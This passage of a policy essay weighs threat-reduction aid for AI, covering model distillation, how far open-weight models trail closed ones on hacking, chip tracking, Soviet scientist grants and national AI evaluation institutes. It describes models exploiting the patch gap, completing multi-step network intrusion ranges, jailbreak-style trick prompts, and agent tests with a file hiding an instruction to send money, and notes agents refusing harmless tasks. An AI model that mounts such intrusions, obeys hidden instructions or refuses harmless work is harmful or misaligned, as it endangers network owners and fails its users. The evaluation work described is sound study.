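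It is less clear how much of China's AI progress distillation explains. In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, called it the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and said it made training a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper. Their joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes proxy services that disguise where requests come from and premium subscriptions shared among teams. China rejects the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), which adds that developers also buy logs of other people's conversations, a practice that is harder to stop. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*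 (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

Developers also work things out for themselves. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an article in an AI newsletter, attributes Z.ai's progress to the company being very good at what it does. Researchers at Tsinghua University released the first GLM model in March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT and before there was a Claude to copy. Anyone trying to reproduce a known result also has an advantage over whoever got there first, because they know it is possible and can often read how others did something similar. The chips are perhaps the only thing a donor could guard to prevent this.

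### How long a lead lasts

Several organisations have tried to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. AISI ran its own hacking tests, and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested GLM-5.2 on both hacking and general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index of hacking ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the newest figures and uses a commercial index.

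| Source | Period | Ability | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General; hacking | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |

Some of the disagreement comes from timing, because the lag grows every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka ranks first, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November and 93 days behind a month later. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a rule that bound only American developers would not lengthen the lag.

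The measured lag also depends on the test used. For each day of its study period, Epoch AI looked for the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than the best open one. Because every score is uncertain, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This threshold is generous to open models, and when Epoch AI required a strictly higher score instead, the lag grew to six months.

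Even six months may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show, though it also notes that some private testers use outside hosts that may run open models badly. The gap is wide on the hardest hacking tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in July the American and British institutes found that Kimi K3 did not run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of 41 targets. The best closed models, with safeguards off, did so on an average of 20.

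More recent tests look worse for defenders. The evaluation company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, an OpenAI model available only to approved customers met about 81 percent of the objectives at $17 to $46 an attempt, while a freely available DeepSeek model met 73 percent at $2 to $3. For planning, a donor might assume a lag of three to eight months, and longer for the most difficult attacks.

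An assistance project takes 12 to 18 months. Suppose one starts on the day a frontier model is finished, and open models catch up six months later. In an 18-month project, the donor would spend the last year protecting a model no better than ones anyone can download. Even the quick fixes at the invented developer, which took six months, would be ready just as open models caught up.

A developer that starts behind the frontier has a shorter lead, or none:

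lead over open models = lag of open models − developer's distance behind the frontier

If free models trail the frontier by six months, a developer three months behind the frontier has a three-month lead over them. A developer eight months behind trails the free models by two months, and a thief would do better to download one of those. This rules out aid for many of the start-ups and university laboratories for which it seemed easiest to justify. Some of them may still have a model worth guarding for a special ability, such as one trained on unpublished data about pathogens. The case for aid is stronger for a data center in the Gulf that runs an American company's newest model.

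### Protecting the next model

A developer that trains one model will usually train another, so a security upgrade that comes too late for the first can still protect the second. This is a good reply because it means the donor is paying for the developer's ability to keep each new model secret while secrecy still matters, rather than for the protection of a single model.

How much this is worth depends on the developer's lead. The invented developer would pay about $2 million a year to maintain its security. If it trains one model a year and each has a three-month lead, it pays

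$2 million ÷ 3 = about $670,000 for each month in which a theft would add to the danger

A company that always has a model ahead of the open ones benefits from a year of security spending for all twelve months. Maintaining security upgrades matters more for weights than for uranium, because an upgrade that has decayed after two years may have protected only a couple of models for a few months each.

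Open models trail closed ones by months partly because security has kept the weights of the best closed models from appearing online. In 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it for anyone to download. If that happened to a frontier model, the lag would immediately fall to zero. The measurements show how quickly a capability spreads when nobody leaks it, so a short lag doesn't prove that security is pointless. But a short lag does limit how much preventing a single theft can achieve.

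### What defenders do with a delay

A delay of six months is valuable if somebody uses it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hospital network has 1,000 exploitable flaws and fixes 5 percent of those remaining each month. After six months it still has

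1,000 × 0.95⁶ = about 735

Doubling the delay to a year would bring this down to about 540. Learning to fix 20 percent a month would help a slow defender like the hospital more, leaving it with about 262 after only six months.

Some evidence suggests that defenders do use the time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave 13 large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws and writes programs to exploit them. A study described in a post reproduced by Mediafax compared them with 267 Chinese technology companies that had no access. The 13 disclosed about 120 percent more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per company each month. The gain was only about 40 percent when they were compared with 26 large companies from outside China, which seems the fairer comparison. The evidence is also limited because Anthropic chose the companies, and because disclosing a flaw is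 only a step towards fixing it.

Fixing a software flaw can help attackers. Software projects often publish the corrected code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can work backwards from the correction to the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did this for six releases of the Firefox browser, producing working attacks for about $1,000 each. Defenders who find thousands of flaws during the delay will therefore publish thousands of fixes that attackers can use, and anyone slow to install updates may be worse off.

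October brought so many serious disclosures that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thinks patching has sped up in response, with more people and money going into it, and takes reports of strained emergency teams as a sign that the system is working. This may be right for large companies. But a ministry in a small country is not among the 13, and the delay does it little good unless somebody helps it install the fixes.

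Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. For a defender that Anthropic or OpenAI has not approved, a free model may be the best tool available.

All of this concerns hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. A delay before open models can help someone make a pathogen would be useful only if governments used it to put in place measures such as vaccines or screening of DNA orders, which take longer than a software update.

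### Guarding the chips

Since weights are so hard to keep scarce, a donor could guard advanced AI chips instead, which are physical objects that few companies can make. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating these chips like enriched uranium to keep AI from terrorists and small hostile states. It also reports a correlation of over 95 percent between the computation used to train a model and its benchmark scores.

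Tracking chips would start with records. A seller would need a licence that identified the chips and the buyer, and would have to report resales. Inspectors would visit data centers, where tamper-evident cameras would show that the declared chips were still there, and officials would check that discarded chips had been put out of use. A chip can also work out its own position to within tens or hundreds of kilometers by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places, which is usually enough to tell what country it is in. It could shut down in the wrong country, or whenever it failed to receive a regular permission code.

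Hendrycks and colleagues compare securing AI chips to Nunn–Lugar. Washington wanted Russia to keep track of its uranium because neither side gained if terrorists got it, and they think Washington could encourage China to guard its chips for the same reason. They do not propose an aid program, but a donor could pay for inventories, cameras and inspectors in countries where smugglers buy chips. The State Department's 2026 funding call already offered to help foreign data centers improve their security. Unlike a developer with a secret model, a data center could show the donor what it was guarding.

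One objection is that a dangerous user needs very few chips. Running a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight takes at least thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If a data center has 100,000 chips and its inventory is 99.9 percent accurate, the missing 100 are enough to run seven copies. Nuclear accountants face the same difficulty, since the 25 kilograms of uranium a thief needs was only about 0.004 percent of the Russian material that the Americans wanted to protect. But the thief has to obtain the uranium, while someone with an open model can rent thirteen chips over the internet. Location checks wouldn't detect this because the chips wouldn't move, so the cloud company would have to check its customers.

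A second problem is that the amount of computation needed for a given ability keeps falling, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and gives it about 126 points on its index. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, was trained with about a fifth as many operations and scored 146. This is compatible with the correlation that Hendrycks and colleagues report, because at any one time more computation still produces a better model. But a limit on chips allows more capable models each year unless officials keep lowering it. Governments also cannot keep an inventory of gaming computers, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

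Open release weakens chip controls further. NTIA warned that a country that can download a good model does not need to invest as much in hardware to get one. Its supply of chips would still limit how many copies it could run and whether it could train a better model. Those limits matter a good deal to a hostile state that wants thousands of AI agents working at once, but much less to a terrorist cell.

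Recipients may also object, because a chip that needs regular permission from its American supplier has the kind of "kill switch" that other governments fear. A donor that paid to install it would look like a supplier protecting its leverage. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the chips' built-in features would be imperfect and aim only to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers get. For that limited aim, chip security seems worth funding, mainly against states and large criminal groups. It fits the cooperative threat reduction model better than guarding weights does, because a donor can count the chips before it pays and again a year later.

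### Cyber capacity building

Donors already provide security assistance against a threat that anyone can copy. In cyber capacity building, one country helps another defend its computer networks, typically by paying for emergency response teams, monitoring centers, software, training and help with drafting laws. Malicious software is also a file, and nobody tries to keep an inventory of it. Donors assume that attackers already have it and help the likely victims. The money therefore goes to countries that an attack could badly harm, such as Barbados, even if they have little worth stealing.

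Costa Rica became the best-known case in April 2022, when Conti, a Russian-speaking criminal gang, disabled the finance ministry's tax and customs systems. President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency in May, and late that month another gang attacked the public health service. In March 2023 the United States promised Costa Rica $25 million for cybersecurity, part of it for a central monitoring center. That is more than twelve times what the State Department offered in 2024 for its workshops and pilot at a foreign AI developer. Attacks continued, and in November 2024 criminals broke into the state oil company's systems. Staff had to process fuel sales by hand while American specialists helped with the recovery.

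In July 2022 hackers whom Washington linked to Iran's government took down the website Albanians use for most government services, and in September Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran. A US Cyber Command team worked with Albanian staff to look for intruders on government networks, and the United States promised tens of millions of dollars in aid. Hackers using the same name as the 2022 attackers later claimed to have attacked the parliament and the national statistics institute.

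Neither record shows that the aid failed. The attackers might have done far more damage without it, just as the border guards in Ford's example might have deterred a smuggler. But donors have done little to find out whether the aid helped. In 2023 GAO reported that the State Department had not comprehensively evaluated its aid to help other countries fight cybercrime, and recommended that it do so.

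The number of attacks is a poor measure because it depends on how interested attackers are in the country. A donor could learn more from how long a ministry takes to install an urgent update, or how many days a tax system stays down after an attack. Both are easy to measure before and after the aid, and both are directly relevant to the hospital calculation. A program that raised the hospital's monthly repair rate from 5 to 20 percent would help whether attackers had stolen their model, distilled it or downloaded it for free. It would not help against a pathogen, and it would leave the models as easy to steal as before.

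## Engaging scientists to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading

People who know how to build something dangerous can build it again elsewhere, even if the original is well guarded. In the early 1990s, Western governments worried that Soviet weapons scientists would build weapons for Iran or North Korea, so they paid them to work on other things. Social scientists later compared weapons scientists who received this money with those who did not, which makes this one of the better-studied parts of threat reduction.

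### Weapons scientists without pay

When the Soviet Union collapsed, its research institutes employed between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists, according to estimates in GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001). State funding for science then fell by 75 percent in three years. A memo from PONARS Eurasia, a network of academics, describes nuclear physicists going on hunger strike and looking for work as tram operators. In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, who ran Russia's second-largest nuclear research center, killed himself after failing to get his staff paid for more than five months.

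At least one scientist tried to sell what he knew. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the biological weapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoir that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992. Apparently nothing came of it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* cites an estimate by Andrew Weber, the American who had received the note about Kazakhstan's uranium, that about 300 scientists from the Soviet biological weapons organisation had emigrated, though nobody knew how many had gone to countries that worried the US government.

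*Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) reports that few weapons scientists seemed to have sold secrets by the end of the 1990s, though tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Knowledge could also spread abroad without scientists emigrating. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds (Parrish and Robinson, 2000).

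### How a grant worked

US Secretary of State James Baker and President Boris Yeltsin announced the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow in February 1992. Russia's new parliament would not ratify the agreement, so the center opened provisionally in 1994 and was still operating that way 18 years later. A sister center in Kyiv began funding projects in 1995. The United States and the European Union were the largest donors, followed by Japan.

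A team of scientists first needed approval from its own government, which also certified that the senior members had weapons experience. The State Department could not independently verify that experience or reach scientists whose governments kept them from taking part. Four biological institutes under the Russian defence ministry never submitted a proposal.

American officials reviewed about 1,000 proposals a year. For each one, they checked that the institute was not working with Iran on anything sensitive, that the science was worthwhile, that the results would have only peaceful uses and that senior weapons scientists made up at least half the team. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that would launch several satellites at once because it could also have launched several warheads. Before a board meeting in March 2001, they considered 148 proposals for the Moscow center. They found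 that 92 met their criteria, but they had enough money for only 31.

The centers paid the scientists directly into their personal bank accounts. A senior scientist got $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. The scientist's institute got at most 10 percent of the project's cost for overheads. The centers' staff visited each project at least once, compared timesheets with financial reports and interviewed scientists in confidence. Officials in Kyiv said the worst violation they had found was by a man who charged for days he had spent in hospital and later paid the money back.

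By the end of 2000 the United States had paid about 9,700 senior scientists through the centers, between an eighth and a third of the estimated total. Of the 6,544 who took part in 2000, only 207 worked on the projects full-time, and nearly half worked 50 days or fewer. Part-time scientists could do other work for the rest of the year, including research on Russian nuclear weapons, and the centers had no right to see records of it. Inspectors had to give 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit.

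### Whether the grants kept anyone at home

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes to find out whether Western grants changed their willingness to work in rogue states. Half had received such grants. About a fifth of the whole sample said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. In a talk on the survey, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, they give the figure as 12 percent for grant recipients and 25 percent for everyone else. (Two halves at those rates would average 18.5 percent, not the 21 percent the talk gives for the full sample.) The conference paper of the same title adds that Russian grants had no such effect.

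With about 300 people in each group, a gap of 13 percentage points is unlikely to be chance. Suppose that the grants caused all of it. The United States had spent $133.9 million on projects at the two centers by March 2001, or about $13,800 for each senior scientist it had paid, so the cost of changing one mind would be

$13,800 ÷ 0.13 = about $106,000

If only one in fifty of the scientists who would consider moving abroad actually moved, keeping one of them at home would cost about $5.3 million, which seems cheap if that scientist can design a bomb.

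But the grants probably did not cause the whole gap. Scientists who win Western grants tend to be better connected than those who never apply, and have more to lose by moving to North Korea. The fairest comparison would be with scientists who had applied and been turned down, but they made up only 12 percent of the sample, about 72 people. Recipients may also have guessed which answer would protect their funding, since the State Department paid for the survey through the program it was meant to assess. The atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons. It also measured only what scientists said they would consider, and nobody knows how many would have gone.

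In a draft of *Saving Soviet Science*, the economist Ina Ganguli (2011) dealt better with the problem of who gets grants. She studied an emergency program that the financier George Soros started in December 1992. It gave $500, about a year's pay, to any Soviet-trained basic scientist who applied, had at least three papers in approved journals since 1988, and met a few other conditions. Ganguli compared scientists just above the three-paper cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should have been much alike except for the money, so a sharp difference between them afterwards is probably an effect of the grant.

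The grant more than doubled the publications of scientists near the cutoff and kept some of them in science, particularly outside Moscow, where there were fewer other jobs. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) reports that the effects lasted and that over 28,000 scientists received the grant. At $500 each, the grants totaled about $14 million.

The $500 grant seems to have reduced emigration only among scientists in Moscow. A second grant, of $1,000 for the best scientists to share with their teams, seems to have made emigration easier, probably because recipients kept publishing and so stayed attractive to employers abroad. These were basic researchers rather than weapons designers, and many of those who left the former Soviet Union went to the United States, Israel or Europe. Ganguli's study is good evidence that small sums can keep people in research when nobody else is paying, but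 it isn't direct evidence about proliferation.

Some of the money for weapons scientists went to people who had never worked on weapons. In 2007 GAO examined a related Energy Department program, which paid scientists partly through the two centers. Of about 6,450 people on 97 projects, more than half claimed no weapons experience, and 972 were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. The department also claimed to have created 2,790 long-term jobs, but it relied on unverified reports from companies and institutes. At one institute credited with 350 jobs, officials could account for 160, most of them part-time.

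Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon nonproliferation official, told The Moscow Times in *Kremlin Quits 1bln Aid for Weapons Program* that by supporting weapons institutes, the Moscow center had probably undone whatever good it did. That seems too harsh for the mid-1990s, when many scientists would otherwise have gone unpaid. The objection is stronger for the later years, when Russia could pay them itself.

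### How the Moscow center left Russia

Russian officials came to the same view about money. From 2006 they said that the center had finished its job, and some called it a competitor. Russian security agencies had long suspected it of enabling espionage, and officials disliked its tax-free status, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*. President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal in August 2010. The Moscow office closed in July 2015, and the headquarters moved to Astana. ISTC's *Kazakhstan becomes home to International Science and Technology Center* quotes President Nazarbayev expressing his "deep gratitude" for the center's work.

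Schweitzer (2012), the center's first director, thought the decisive problem was that nobody in the Russian government would take responsibility for the center. Its patron, the atomic energy ministry, had become a state corporation with more profitable work. He had predicted that the center would last ten years, but then joined those urging it to continue because that was easier than rethinking it. By his count, more than 30,000 former weapons scientists had taken part.

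Russia, the recipient, ended the arrangement in Moscow, but the center in Kyiv continued. In January 2026, the Trump administration put the Kyiv center on a list of 66 international organisations that the United States, the center's largest donor, would leave. Koblentz writes that Russia had for years falsely accused the center of helping to develop biological weapons, and that Russian state media were delighted by the decision.

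### Why a salary grant has little hold on AI researchers

The grants worked, as far as they did, because the scientists were poor and had few other offers, whereas leading AI researchers are in high demand. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That is an extreme case, but pay of several hundred thousand dollars a year is ordinary at the top American companies.

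Soros got his results with about a year's pay per scientist. To give 28,000 AI researchers a year's pay at $500,000 each, a donor would need

28,000 × $500,000 = $14 billion

or a thousand times what he spent on the individual grants. The $110 million that the State Department's threat reduction office offered for all its work in 2026 would cover 220 people. Even then the money might change little. Ganguli points out that research grants in rich countries usually have disappointing effects, because scientists who miss one can find another.

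AI researchers' employers would also be less cooperative than Soviet institutes were. A Western grant helped a Soviet institute pay for heating and helped its staff survive. A private AI company would lose a valuable employee's time and might have to explain its work to a foreign government. It would probably refuse to let employees take part, and they have little reason to ask.

It is also harder to define what the donor would be paying people not to do. Russia and the United States both wanted to keep missile designers from moving to Tehran. But it is normal for AI engineers to move between companies, and in California, where several leading developers are based, employers generally cannot enforce contracts that forbid it. Engineers who leave may take unpublished training methods with them, but companies already pay heavily to keep people who know these methods. Much of the rest of what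 engineers know is in published papers, so paying them to stay would not keep it from spreading.

The original premise, that a donor can engage the people who understand the danger, therefore fails for the researchers who know most about frontier models. It may still hold for people outside that market, such as a biologist who can train models on pathogen data and whose university has lost its funding, or the staff of a bankrupt start-up in a country with few other employers. In Ganguli's study, the grant did the most to keep scientists in research where they had the fewest alternatives.

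### Paying for safety work instead

A donor is more likely to succeed in getting more people to work on safety than in keeping experts away from dangerous employers. Many countries have researchers who could do this work but nobody to employ them. In 2024 the State Department offered $2 million for its AI security pilot and workshops. The same amount would fund 40 research posts in these countries for a year, assuming $50,000 each for salary and computing, compared with perhaps four in San Francisco.

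Several programs already do something like this, though none is a threat reduction program. The Alignment Project is the closest to the old science centers. Britain's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with about £15 million and partners that included its Canadian counterpart. It offered grants of up to £1 million for research on keeping AI systems under control, and researchers outside Britain could apply. MATS, a fellowship program in Berkeley and London, pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers for about three months. ILINA, in Nairobi, offers fellowships to African researchers on a much smaller scale.

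MATS has reported that about 80 percent of its earlier alumni work on AI safety. The figure is encouraging but has the same weakness as Ball and Gerber's, since people who apply for a safety fellowship already want to work on safety. A donor could use Ganguli's method and follow up applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 70 percent of them also went into safety work, the fellowship would account for only about ten of the eighty alumni per hundred who work on safety.

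Her finding on team grants suggests that donors should be careful about where they place fellows. A fellowship in London may lead a London company to hire a researcher from Nairobi, which is good for the researcher and perhaps for safety, but leaves Kenya without the expert it was supposed to gain. Multi-year posts at a Kenyan university would be more likely to keep researchers in the country. A donor could also require fellows to return home for a time, though that is hard to enforce and might put off the best applicants.

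Professional norms cost less than salaries and could reach people whom a donor cannot afford to hire. Most of the Russian scientists in the survey favored controls on weapons researchers working abroad, and many felt responsible for how others used their work. But *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a later paper on the same data, finds that younger scientists were more likely to put individual interests first. AI is a young field, so nobody should assume that its researchers will refuse a dangerous job if they have never been asked to think about the question. Training could at least get them to agree on specifics, such as what to leave out of a paper and whom to tell when a model does something alarming, though they might not act on that agreement against an employer's wishes.

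American threat reduction money cannot go to China, but scientists can talk to each other without a grant, so personal contact may be the part of the old program most worth copying there. Since October 2023, senior Chinese and Western researchers have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on a list of things AI systems should never do, such as copy themselves without human approval. Their statement did not bind any government or company, but the signatories know each other, which could be useful in an emergency if officials have stopped talking.

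Contact between scientists is easier to keep up if no single government funds or hosts it. The Moscow center survived by moving to Kazakhstan, but by then it could no longer reach the Russian scientists it was set up for. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general at Harvard, told The Moscow Times that the Russian security service and the FBI had both worried that joint projects would leak secrets. With AI, company lawyers would worry too. Meetings about how to test a model or report an accident would worry them less than meetings about how to train one, and would still give each side someone to contact on the other.

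## Building the capacity to evaluate AI models in other countries

A fellowship can teach a Kenyan graduate how to test AI models, but she will also need an employer, computing power and a model to test. A donor could help her government provide all three. This looks easier than securing model weights, because test software costs almost nothing to copy and governments have their own reasons to want the results. But the companies with the most capable models decide who may test them.

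### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator needs engineers to write the software that gives a model its tasks, lets it use tools and records what it does. The engineers also have to work out whether a failure came from the model or from a bug in the test. The evaluator also needs specialists to assess the model's answers, such as a virologist to judge whether an answer about a pathogen would help someone cause harm, or a Telugu speaker to tell whether an apparent refusal in Telugu is a real one.

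The model should not have seen the test tasks in training, because otherwise a high score may only mean that it memorised the answers. Some tasks are too dangerous to publish, so the evaluator also needs isolated computers and vetted staff. If it tests a closed model by sending requests to it, the model runs on the developer's chips and the evaluator needs little more than a budget for tokens. To test an open-weight model, the evaluator has to own or rent chips.

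*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) argues that an evaluator can have most of this and still not be independent, because it must also be free to choose its methods and publish its findings, and be able to repeat a test and to keep going when a grant ends. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked at twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and rated only two as highly independent. One was a speech recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda, which used about 20 hours of high-end chip time paid for by an American foundation. The other, a South African study of sentiment in tweets, relied on volunteers to label the data.

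The other projects depended more on outsiders. IrokoBench, a test set in 17 African languages, relied on five short-term sources of support. Uhura, another test set, used free credits from OpenAI to test OpenAI's models, and several of its co-authors worked for the company. None of the projects had documented access to a company's model before its release. Adan and colleagues admit that the link between resources and independence is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run tests as part of independence.

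A shortage of chips is not always the obstacle. In one of the twelve projects, researchers in Barcelona used a single ordinary graphics card to train a program that reads fetal ultrasound scans, and tested it on scans from hospitals in five African countries. The hospitals collected the scans but had no documented part in designing the study or analysing the results.

### How Britain tested Claude Mythos Preview

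The law firm Stephenson Harwood writes that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. An access agreement has to settle how long the evaluators have access, whether the developer switches off any safeguards for them, and what they may publish. AISI has no legal power to demand any of this, so it depends on the developer's goodwill.

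AISI already had suitable tests because it has been measuring hacking ability since 2023 and building harder tasks as models improve. In the simpler tests, called capture the flag, a model must break into a vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level tasks. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed them 73 percent of the time.

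A real intruder has to string together dozens of such steps. To test whether a model can do this, AISI built cyber ranges, which are practice networks made to be attacked. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. Going from reconnaissance to full control takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Its staff told the model to attack and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

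Ten attempts is a small sample. With three successes, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. In May the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of the model had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, but the improvement could be due to chance. The newer version's results on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems, are better evidence of progress. It completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts, after the earlier version and every other model had failed to complete it.

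AISI said it could not tell from the first results whether the model would get into a well-defended network, because its ranges had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. It advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep logs, and referred them to a scheme run by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

Running such a test costs much less than building it. At an invented average price of $10 per million tokens, the attempts on The Last Ones would cost

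10 attempts × 100 million tokens × $10 per million tokens = $10,000

Almost any government could afford that, but far fewer could find people able to build a 32-step network and notice when a model failed because of a fault in the network.

### Budgets and staff

AISI is the best-funded body of its kind. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts AISI's budget at about £66 million a year. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the figure at about $15 million, which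 includes part of a government loan, and says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to make CAISI permanent by law, thinks it needs closer to $100 million a year, though his bill provides $20 million. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told him at a hearing that testing experts are hard to recruit because private companies pay much more. Canada's institute started with C$50 million for five years, which is less than AISI now spends in one year.

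Even Britain relies on help from the companies whose models it tests. A new national biosecurity initiative will get £165 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) by techUK, a trade association that welcomes the arrangement. Adan and colleagues would probably be more wary, because they treat credits that a provider can withdraw as only partly under the evaluator's control.

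A small country could start with much less. At hypothetical prices, an institute with eight engineers and analysts at $60,000 each, part-time specialists for $120,000, computing for $100,000 and a secure room for $100,000 would cost $800,000 a year. AISI's annual budget would pay for about a hundred such institutes. These institutes could run tests that others had built, though they could not build one like The Last Ones themselves.

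### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members changed the name in December 2025 and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They still test for safety under the new name.

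In July 2026 the network's members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide covers how to choose a test, how to bring out a model's full ability and how to make results from different evaluators comparable. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, had announced in February that CAISI would use the network's discussions to advocate for American interests.

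The network has published three joint tests, none of them more recent than July 2025, as far as Adan and colleagues could find.

| Date | What the members tested | Models | Who ran the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Standard question sets, one of them in 14 languages | Llama 3.1 405B | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 for safeguards | Singapore, Britain |
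| July 2025 | Agents' handling of fraud and private data in nine languages; hacking | Two unnamed models in each part | Singapore, Britain |

In the first test, Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second test. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, some of which asked for help with crimes or private information or tried to trick the model into misbehaving. Singapore ran the prompts through the models, and another AI model, the "judge", marked the answers. Native speakers then marked them again.

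The speakers found 85 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 percent. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages. Both models performed worst when users tried to trick them. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of these attempts.

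Translation also caused problems. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but Canada's evaluators judged the Cantonese answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016. A question in Telugu about a man in Yokohama produced a jumbled answer that switched into English and mentioned the birthplace of the actress Reese Witherspoon. Such an answer is useless, but hard to classify as safe or dangerous.

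The judge model disagreed with the human markers on 19 percent of Japanese answers and 15 percent of Telugu ones. In many of these cases, the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge rated the answer acceptable because of the warning. A donor that gave a new institute a judge model without native speakers to check it would pass on these mistakes.

For the third test, the members gave AI agents tasks such as submitting an application under a false identity, or reading a file that contained a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent. These rates make the agents seem more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or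 being unable to use its tools. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks went wrong in execution.

The members ran 156 tasks once for each model in each language. At a pass rate of 46 percent, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156) = about 0.08

or 8 percentage points either way. The larger model's results ranged from about 33 percent in one language to 57 percent in another, so some of the differences between languages are probably real, but a gap of a few points means little. English came out slightly ahead overall, though only because of the larger model.

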